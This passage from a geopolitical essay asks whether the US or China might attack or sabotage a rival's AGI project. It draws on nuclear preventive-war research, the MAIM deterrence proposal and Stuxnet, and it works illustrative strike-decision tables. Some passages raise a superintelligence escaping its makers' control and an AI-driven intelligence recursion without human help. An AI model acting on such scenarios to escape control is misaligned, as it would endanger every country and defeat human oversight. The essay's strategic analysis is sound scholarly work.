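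The forecast also depends on what counts as an attack. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* notes the near absence of large, direct conventional wars between nuclear states. But Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, found that among pairs of nuclear-armed states, a shift from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance is associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarized dispute, to 10.5 times its earlier level. These disputes range from threats and shows of force to fighting. The usual explanation is that when neither side fears losing its arsenal to a surprise attack, both feel safer starting small fights.

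The nuclear record suggests that a limited attack on an AI project is very unlikely if it is like a large war, but could well happen if it is more like a border clash, in which case secure arsenals might make it more likely. Trager's result comes from a small number of rivalries, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but the result undermines the assumption that great powers with secure arsenals leave each other alone.

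Except for the yearly figures, the estimates in the table also apply only when a government is already considering an attack. A forecaster who accepted the 20 percent in the first row, and thought there was a one-in-four chance that Washington or Beijing would consider an attack over AI, would put the risk of an attack at 5 percent. Nuclear history provides little evidence about how likely either government is to consider one.

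### Later work and the attacks on Iran

Fuhrmann and Kreps's data end in 2000, so later strikes can test their predictors. Israel had fought Syria several times and had exchanged fire with Iran in 2024. The United States had fought Iran at sea in the 1980s. Syria and Iran were both autocratic and had sharply different interests from their attackers. The predictors fit every strike since 2000, but they also fit the United States and North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006 without being attacked. They are better at identifying which states are in danger than at predicting when, or whether, an attack will come.

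*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models one state that can invest in a nuclear programme and another that sees its progress only imperfectly. If they have no deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Chance decides when the programme advances and whether the observer notices, so the model produces both surprise bombs and mistaken wars. Bas and Coe say that, contrary to earlier studies, a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of it explain most of what has happened between such pairs of states.

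The model also explains how a lack of news can lead to an attack. The programme has to pass through two stages, and in each period the observer either learns which stage it has reached or learns nothing. Suppose a first-stage programme has a 20 percent chance of advancing in each period, and a second-stage programme has a 10 percent chance of producing a bomb, which everyone would notice. By Bas and Coe's formula, after one period without news the observer should put the chance that the programme has reached the second stage at 18 percent. This rises to 59 percent after five periods and 80 percent after ten. At some point the observer may prefer attacking to waiting, although it has learned nothing new. If the two chances are swapped, the estimate levels off at 44 percent, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a bomb by then.

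The renewed war on Iran in February 2026 fits the model fairly well, since it followed eight months without inspections of the main sites. But Washington also had aims beyond the nuclear programme, which the model leaves out. The attack of June 2025 fits Israel's view that Iran had passed a critical threshold, but not the American judgement that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann notes that neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was on the verge of building nuclear weapons when Israel attacked. Israel seems to have worried less about an imminent bomb than about soon losing an easy target.

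In a follow-up, Bas and Coe argue that a deal is possible only if there would be damaging conflict without one, and that it is most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or thought to be close to success. North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States fits this pattern. The argument also affects how to read the count of four attacks in eleven, because a government that gets a deal has not shown that it judged the consequences of a strike too serious. Iran's programme was far advanced in June 2025 and Washington was negotiating with Tehran, but Israel attacked before there was a deal.

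Bas and Coe's model is less informative about nuclear-armed targets than it seems. They prove that no war occurs once the second state has the bomb, but this holds because the bomb is the last change in relative strength in the model, so the two sides can then always find terms that both prefer to fighting. The proof does not cover a later technology that shifts power again, which would bring back the risk of war.

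Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, attributes preventive force to the beliefs of individual leaders rather than to the balance of power or the design of institutions. Using archives rather than statistics, she compares how five American presidents, from Kennedy to George W. Bush, dealt with China, Iraq and North Korea, and how Israeli prime ministers, including Begin, handled similar choices. If she is right, the number of independent cases is closer to the number of leaders than to the number of years, and a forecast for a future crisis depends heavily on who is in office.

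The attacks on Iran support her only in part. Trump left Iran's nuclear sites alone in his first term and bombed them in his second. Netanyahu said in March 2012 that "none of us can afford to wait much longer", but Israel waited thirteen more years. His stated belief had barely changed by 2025. By then, though, Iran was enriching uranium much closer to weapons grade, as Bas and Coe would emphasise, and in 2024 Israel had badly weakened both Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, which made an attack less risky. Both changes came before the attack, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

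## Whether the stakes of AGI could outweigh the costs

American officials who studied an attack on the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programme could imagine their country carrying on after the rival built its first bomb, less safe but with stronger forces of its own. People who think AGI is a different kind of threat usually mean that the state that comes second might be unable to carry on.

### What the losing state might fear

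In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI have claimed for it:

- offensive military and cyber power that other states could not protect themselves against
- defences that could stop even a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to transform the balance of power
- information tools that could manipulate a rival's political system and reprogram it.

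Nuclear weapons gave their owners only offensive power, and rivals soon had it too. AGI's defences would probably frighten a nuclear-armed rival most, because the side that had them could threaten the other without being threatened in return. Second-strike capability, which Goldstein and Salib say played a central part in keeping the superpowers out of total war, would then protect only the side with AGI.

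In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by Americans who want to race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first is that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and care most about survival. If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China and Russia would rationally see an American ASI project as a threat to their existence, because ASI could be decisive only by breaking the nuclear deterrent that keeps them safe. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". That phrase is unlikely to reassure Russia, because 1991 is the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

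On their account, a state can race without a significant risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what ASI would mean, do not know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. In their view, secrecy is unlikely because the project would be so large.

Katzke and Futerman assume the race advocates' premises without defending them. They also say that ASI would be decisive only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power, since rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. Their argument is therefore strong against someone who wants to race because ASI would be decisive and also thinks the race is safe, but it leaves open whether ASI would be decisive.

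### Fearon's case that a nuclear-armed state stays safe

Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed state would remain safe from conquest whoever reached AGI first. Swarms of AGI-directed drones would help an invader win battles, and faster economic growth would pay for more drones, but neither would protect the invader's own cities from nuclear retaliation. To protect them, the invader would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon doubts AGI can provide either.

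A disarming strike would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people all working on the day. If it required 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the whole operation would succeed 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per step, it would succeed 90 percent of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that some of the enemy's weapons survive. These figures are only a rough guide, because real failures are not independent and an attacker can aim several missiles at each target.

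The bigger difficulty is that the attacker could not know which figure applied, because nobody can rehearse the operation. An AGI might run better simulations, but Fearon points out that its owners would have trouble telling whether its forecasts had improved or had become badly misleading. He also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer.

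A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders would avoid some of these problems, but its effects would be temporary. The attacker would have to follow it with bombing or bring down the government before the target recovered. The target could also isolate its nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes.

Fearon expects the target to react to a growing threat, and many of the target's options do not require AGI. It could build decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide weapons on the seabed, in orbit or inside the attacker's own country. Worry about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. Fearon's co-author Andrew Lim has suggested that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could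 move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

Fearon thinks a nearly perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, which no computer can predict, and decoys would multiply the number of objects to track. Even if a shield stopped every missile, an enemy could smuggle in small nuclear devices along drug-trafficking routes. He concludes that AGI would give its owner little power to coerce a nuclear-armed state over its most important interests, because that state could always respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

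The argument is strongest on conquest and weaker on some other things a government might fear. Fearon accepts that early use of AGI on the battlefield could decide who holds marginal territory, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In his 1995 article, a declining state fights to avoid the worse terms it will have to accept later, even if nobody means to invade it. By that standard, a government could lose a lot from a rival's AGI while remaining quite safe from conquest, though its loss would still be well short of national ruin.

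Fearon's argument is also weak on information control. He has no countermeasure to an AGI that could brainwash leaders or make a large majority of a population believe whatever its owner wanted. He thinks this is fanciful and expects AI propaganda to increase distrust and division. He may be right, but this is closer to a guess than his case against the disarming strike, which rests on well-understood engineering problems.

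Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that people trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had already answered this kind of argument, which he calls "Calvinball" after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI could have any power imaginable, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, and racing would make no sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The gorilla comparison is a good reason to be less certain of Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't help a government estimate how large or how likely the loss would be, and a government needs some estimate of both to choose between attacking and waiting.

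### What leaders believe

Mueller's argument can hold even if Fearon is right. He argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe and expect about AGI than on how fast it is actually approaching. A leader who had never studied sensor data or decoys might hear from frightened advisers that a rival was months from being able to launch a disarming strike. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race might feel as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

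The people with most influence over these beliefs often have reasons to exaggerate. Mueller says that AI companies and their backers attract investment by promising enormous power, while the US government has a relatively small voice. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. He and a RAND colleague have also proposed a strategy for avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, mainly by making the American AI industry harder to cripple (Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether the race makes war more likely and answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Telling officials what AI may become could therefore add to the danger, though Clark recognises that most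 people would think it crazy to keep them in the dark.

Leaders also have to judge what a rival would do with AGI. Patell and Guest think American restraint today is weak evidence of restraint later. They add that a country that has become vastly stronger may see the consequences of breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, as trivial. Private companies build most American AI, but that may not reassure rivals either. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

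But a leader considering an attack must also believe that it would work and that the retaliation would be bearable. Mueller notes that leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war, and that successful deterrence is far more common than war. He doesn't see why deterrence should fail over AI unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. Fearon allows that fear of a first strike could make nuclear powers more dangerous to each other during a crisis. Their views are closer than their chapters suggest, since both think a planned attack on a great power is unlikely and Mueller is more worried about what panic could do.

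### When both losses mean ruin

The earlier great-power example put the loss from a rival's new capability at 100 and the loss from large-scale retaliation at 1,000. A government that accepts the stakes argument would say that 100 is far too low. Katzke and Futerman write that a rival would face a "similar threat" from full-scale American nuclear retaliation and from letting the United States develop ASI. In the rule s × q × L > K + r × N, this raises L to 1,000, the same as N. The table shows the result, with the direct cost K kept at 10.

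| Change to the great-power example | L | N | q | s | r | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9 | 110 |
| L raised to equal N | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90 | 110 |
| Both losses ten times larger again | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 900 | 1,010 |
| L equal to N, exploitation more likely | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 120 | 110 |
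| L equal to N, retaliation less likely | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 90 | 60 |

Raising the stakes tenfold is not enough to justify a strike, because 90 is still less than 110. Making both losses larger still doesn't change the answer. When L and N are equal, dividing both sides of the rule by L gives

s × q > r + K / L.

As the losses grow, K / L shrinks towards zero, and the decision depends on whether s × q is greater than r. Here a strike lowers the chance of ruin from the rival's AGI by s × q, or 9 percentage points, and raises the chance of ruin in a war by r, or 10 points. The government is trading one risk of ruin for another, and if both outcomes are equally bad, only their probabilities matter.

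A government could call the risk of nuclear war "a price worth paying", in Patell and Guest's phrase, without thinking that anything is worse than nuclear war. It would only have to believe that attacking removed more danger than it added.

The higher stakes make the case for restraint much less secure, however. In the original example the cost was twelve times the gain, so a leader could badly misjudge any of the numbers and still be right not to strike. With equal losses the cost is only a fifth higher than the gain. If q rose from 30 percent to 37, or r fell from 10 percent to just under 8, the gain would exceed the cost, and no intelligence service can estimate either figure that closely.

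The most plausible values probably favour restraint. If a government gives even odds to each of Patell and Guest's three doubts, q is one eighth, so s × q is less than 4 percent. The government would then strike only if it put the chance of large-scale retaliation below about 3 percent. Katzke and Futerman think a government might put the chance that low. They argue that both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, so an attacker could hope to keep a limited strike from escalating.

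Rendall and colleagues also think states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy did accept a serious risk then, but even with missiles within reach of American cities, he chose a naval blockade because he wanted a less risky option than the air strike some of his advisers favored. Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, which is how training an AI model would look to most people.

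The value of r should include only the risk that the strike adds. One concern is that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war. Suppose a leader already sees a 4 percent chance of nuclear war over Taiwan and thinks attacking the rival's AI would raise the total to 10 percent. The strike adds only 6 points, so its expected cost is 70, less than the gain of 90. A government that thinks war is coming anyway therefore has less reason to hold back.

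The stakes may also include losing control of the technology. Rendall and colleagues treat this as the one new danger in an AI race, since past arms races risked only defeat or war. It could raise L above N, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers could threaten every country, including those that stayed out of the race. But a government's own project carries the same danger, which bombing a rival's project would not remove. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody race, but races only because it expects the other to. Governments that most feared losing control would have more reason to seek an agreement than to attack, provided each could check that the other was keeping to it.

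### Not knowing whether or when AGI will arrive

The value of q also includes the chance that the rival's project succeeds. Suppose that the example's q of 0.3 combines an even chance that the project will reach AGI with a 60 percent chance that the rival would then exploit it. If the leader knew that the project would succeed, the expected gain from striking would be 180 against a cost of 110, and a strike would make sense. If the leader knew that it would fail, a strike would gain nothing for the same cost. Because the leader doesn't know, the expected gain is the 90 in the table, which is less than the cost of 110, so the leader waits.

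Waiting also lets the leader learn more about whether the project will succeed. Suppose the leader becomes 70 percent sure that it will. Attacking now is worth 126 minus 110, or 16. Attacking after clear evidence appears is worth 70, if the evidence comes early enough to act on. If m is the chance that a project that would succeed produces such evidence in time, waiting is worth 0.7 × m × 70, or 49 × m, which exceeds 16 whenever m is above about a third. A leader who expects a better chance of warning than that should therefore wait, even though attacking now looks better than never attacking. This calculation assumes that a later strike would work as well as an early one, which may not be true if the project spreads to more sites.

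So uncertainty favours restraint as long as leaders expect to see AGI coming, but they might not. Katzke and Futerman's condition for a decisive advantage was a sudden leap, which would give the least warning. Rendall and colleagues think that an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently improving itself at an accelerating rate. That would be clear evidence, but leaders might have very little time to act on it. According to the abstract reproduced in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, Mueller thinks that uncertainty about AGI could either increase the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

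In Kreps and colleagues, contributors disagree about which kind of uncertainty to expect. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that economies and armed forces will take more than a few years to absorb it. He also expects outsiders to find it hard to follow progress closely. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is a long ambiguous period before AGI, because governments will misjudge each other's capabilities, and she suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage expects that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work, and he thinks speed itself is the problem because it rewards cutting corners on safety.

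The model explains both worries. A long ambiguous period does little harm if each government trusts its intelligence to warn it. Without that trust, suspicion can build up as it does in Bas and Coe's model, where the observer eventually attacks without having learned anything new. A fast race shortens the period of suspicion but also leaves less time to respond to a warning.

IAPS expects China to be able to follow technical developments inside American AI projects, because China has capable spies and American security probably won't be good enough to keep them out. That would give Beijing a better chance of timely warning than Washington had about Lanzhou in 1964. Poor American security may therefore make a Chinese attack less likely.

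### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and ask how this would affect relations between states. They set out a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war, apply it to AGI, and use three scenarios to examine how pressure to attack might lead to war. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

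The second finding reverses the usual picture, in which the country that is behind lashes out. The strike rule suggests why this finding could be right. A state that is behind has to act on a forecast about a technology nobody has seen. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, so it would put q higher. AGI might also help it find targets, which would raise s, and blunt retaliation, which would lower r. If q were 0.6 and r were 0.05, with s still at 0.3 and L at 1,000, the expected gain would be 180 and the cost 60.

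There is good reason to doubt that L would be 1,000, though, because a state that loses a monopoly returns to a balance with its rival, which the superpowers lived with for decades, whereas a state that never gets AGI might face subjugation. If L were 300 for the monopolist, the gain would fall to 54, just below the cost. And if Fearon is right that AGI offers no reliable protection against nuclear retaliation, r would go back to 0.1 and the cost to 110. On these figures, an attack to keep a monopoly makes sense only if the monopolist fears parity almost as much as defeat, or thinks AGI has made it safe from retaliation.

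The closest historical parallel is the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which the United States let lapse without attacking. American officials did not expect a Soviet bomb so soon and doubted that they could win a war even with atomic weapons. An AGI monopolist might have neither reason to wait, since it could see its rival catching up and might believe its new weapons would work. But a rival could also steal the research and end the monopoly before its owner had time to attack.

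### What Washington and Beijing said and did in 2026

President Trump's public statements suggest that he thinks the stakes are very high. Rendall and colleagues quote him saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is leading China and will stay ahead. The claim to be leading also matters, because a president who believes he is ahead has no reason to attack his rival to keep it from getting there first.

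American export policy is better evidence than slogans, because restricting exports means giving up sales. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, but it has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that believed a Chinese AGI would mean national ruin, and that these chips brought it much closer, would hardly allow their sale. Washington may think that Chinese AGI is a long way off, that the sales do little to speed it up, or that the danger is mainly commercial.

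In late September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes this announcement alongside a nearly identical one from China's State Council, which calls the subject "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI super intelligence. Trump introduced the name because he dislikes the word "AI", and he uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole. The dialogue's title is therefore not evidence that either government expects machines far more capable than people.

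Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in November, before travelling to China for Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi. The two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They would also be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. In the same speech, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

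After the leaders met, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it". He also opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

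These are the words and actions of governments that regard AI as a serious competition with some shared dangers. Neither has publicly described the other's AI programme as a threat to its existence, as Kennedy's officials came close to doing with China's bomb. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government considering an attack would have strong reason not to say so, and an incident channel is easy enough to set up that two governments might do it whatever they privately feared.

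In the United States, the most alarmed public statements have concerned loss of control. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of superintelligent AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If such fears came to dominate American policy, they would be directed at American companies at least as much as at China.

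Chinese views matter more for the danger of an attack to prevent AGI, because China is more likely to be behind. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. IAPS reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. This scepticism keeps q low in Beijing for now. But if the sceptics are wrong, Chinese leaders would discover it late, when the American lead was already large and little time was left to catch up or negotiate.

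## How the means of attack change the costs

The calculations so far have mostly assumed an open attack, such as a missile strike on data centres, which the victim would notice at once and could trace. A government could also try to slow a rival's AI project in secret. If secret attacks are much less likely to bring large-scale retaliation, a government might sabotage a project that it would not risk bombing.

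### The claim that sabotage is easy

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they hope that this prospect will discourage such bids. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They think that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, and that MAIM therefore already describes relations between the leading AI powers. In their account, a worried state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and consider striking data centres only if those failed.

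The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, but Iran is a weak state, and the cost argument predicts sabotage and bombing against weak states anyway.

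Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons to think sabotage would work. Developers of the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The best chips come through supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could protect itself against all this, but the time and money needed would slow it down in the race.

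It is less clear in what sense MAIM "already" exists. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal mixes a prediction with a recommendation. A reply under their article defends the proposal but concedes that the paper could have been clearer. It takes the prediction to be that states can cripple each other's AI projects and would have good reason to if a rival pulled far ahead. That is much easier to defend than a claim about how governments behave now. Mazarr sees little sign that either the United States or China thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

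Oscar Delaney of IAPS gives a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which he treats as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more. But the first two steps already include a six-month delay, so on his figures the chance of that delay is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down.

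Either figure is far higher than we would expect from the nuclear record for attacks between great powers. Delaney counts cyberattacks and deniable sabotage as well as missiles, and he thinks the likelihood falls steeply as the methods become more violent.

### How much delay an attack would buy

In the rule s × q × L > K + r × N, sabotage helps the attacker only if s, the share of the danger it removes, stays reasonably large. Critics of MAIM doubt that s would stay that large. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner of a destroyed data centre can rebuild it or move its work elsewhere, and that developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

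Destroying an AI project's building would also leave much of the project's work intact. A trained model is a set of files, so an owner who keeps a copy elsewhere still has the model after a fire. The researchers still know what they learned, as Iraq's scientists did after Israel bombed Osirak.

Some of this disagreement is about what an attacker wants to achieve. Mazarr and his colleagues consider attacks meant to cripple a whole country's AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires only that an attacker disrupt the few projects closest to superintelligence, and Delaney agrees with them that computing power is very centralised for now. An attacker could probably delay the leading project without coming near to crippling the industry. Delaying a project will become harder as developers learn to spread training over more sites.

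A short delay can also matter more in a race than it did in the nuclear cases. After Israel destroyed the Iraqi reactor, a two-year delay meant Iraq might get the same bomb two years later. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. If that gap held, an attack that delayed American development by six months could erase the lead, provided China's own work continued. But using the delay to catch up is also what would most alarm the United States. Delaney expects that China would probably trigger American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

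A government that mainly wants to catch up could steal the rival's model instead. The reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article describes theft as arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. Theft does no visible damage, so the victim has less reason to retaliate. However, a government with fewer chips may fall behind even with the same model, and Delaney thinks China could be in this position.

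An attacker might also sabotage a model without stopping its development. Delaney points out that a government that suspected tampering might not trust its models with sensitive military work, and that a rival could cause this suspicion just by claiming to have tampered with them. Such distrust would do more to keep AI out of weapons and war planning than to slow research, but military use is what a nuclear-armed rival would fear most.

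### The threshold for retaliation

Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, thinks nuclear and conventional forces may do much to deter large attacks on either country's AI industry, because crippling the American one would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks". He is also sure that limited or ambiguous attacks below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, and he suggests that even the victim may not know in advance.

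Wildeford and Delaney warn that the threshold for nuclear retaliation could be lower than an attacker hopes. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might then prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

The risk also depends on attribution, the victim's ability to work out who attacked it. A state could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hope to hide a smaller attack. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter a government that expects to remain hidden. He adds that attacks subtle enough to hide may achieve less. In the rule, secrecy lowers r and probably s.

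The table repeats the great-power example, with the losses from a rival's AGI and from large-scale retaliation both set at 1,000. If the victim has a 30 percent chance of identifying a secret attacker and, after identifying it, a 10 percent chance of responding on a large scale, then r is 0.03 and the expected cost falls from 110 to 40. As before, all the numbers are invented.

| Attack | s | q | r | Expected gain | Expected cost | Attack? |
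|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90 | 110 | No |
| Secret sabotage, little delay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 30 | 40 | No |
| Secret sabotage, more delay | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| The same, with the attacker twice as likely to be identified | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 60 | 70 | No |

The answer depends on whether sabotage removes more or less than about 13 percent of the danger. An intelligence service could not estimate that share to within a few points, so two careful advisers with the same information could reach opposite conclusions. Better attribution protects even a victim that has repaired none of its weaknesses. Mueller recommends investing in it partly because it threatens nobody.

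A government that sabotages a project once may do it again, particularly if the first operation only caused a delay. Suppose that each operation removes a fifth of the remaining danger. The first is worth 60, the second 48 and the third 38.4, so the attacker stops after two. Its total risk of large-scale retaliation is then about 6 percent. This assumes that the victim learns nothing from the first attack, but in practice it would probably improve its defences and look harder for the culprit.

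Very small operations are the hardest to deter. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI cost the attacker very little, so a government has little reason to hold back from them even if they will probably fail. With a direct cost of 1 and a 0.2 percent chance of large-scale retaliation, the expected cost is 3, and an operation that removed just over 1 percent of the danger would be worth trying. Low-level interference between the two countries is therefore much more plausible than a serious attack, and it would be a poor guide to how far they would go.

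Retaliating in kind may not deter such attacks. If China damaged an American AI project and the United States damaged a Chinese one in return, China could come out ahead, because the project it lost would be weaker than the one it damaged. Mueller concludes that the threatened punishment would have to go beyond the attacker's AI industry. But a threat of larger punishment is harder to believe when the attack was small.

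Delaney thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot compete by building its own. An American government that found evidence of sabotage would therefore have at least two nuclear-armed suspects, and might hesitate to punish either.

### Stuxnet

The best-known case of sabotage instead of bombing is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. The worm probably wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of the delay to its programme range from almost nothing to about two years. The worm also spread to computers outside the plant, where security researchers found it in 2010.

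Iran did not fire missiles in response to Stuxnet. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with a wave of cyberattacks on American banks, which many analysts saw as revenge. When Israel openly bombed Natanz and other sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles throughout the campaign. Since both attacks targeted the same country, this is some evidence that the means of attack affects the response. But the 2025 attack was also far larger and killed senior officials, which could also explain the difference.

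Iran was a weak state in both 2010 and 2025. Its response to Stuxnet may have been mild because it could do little harm to the United States. If so, a great power might respond quite differently to similar damage. There is no known case of comparable peacetime sabotage of a great power's nuclear programme.

Iran also kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and fifteen years later the United States and Israel bombed its plants. If sabotage likewise delayed an AI project by only a year or two, the attacker would again have to choose between waiting and attacking openly, and its opponent would be better prepared.

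### Whether the threat would deter

MAIM is meant to stop dangerous projects mainly by threat, so that rivals seldom have to carry out sabotage. But secret sabotage conveys a threat poorly. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a company that blames its own software learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project can deter a state no matter who would cause the loss. They also say that a target can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. To learn this, the target must at least recognise the damage as sabotage and guess why someone did it. An attacker that wants to send a message therefore has to give up some of the secrecy that made r low.

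*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. These include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to respond when a rival crosses it.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human help. Delaney objects that even this line is fuzzy, because a company can automate its research gradually. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months or years, and that inspections agreed in advance could support earlier and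 more precise limits.

They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though the threshold is unclear. This is a fair point, but the example also counts against MAIM. If an unclear nuclear threat deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.

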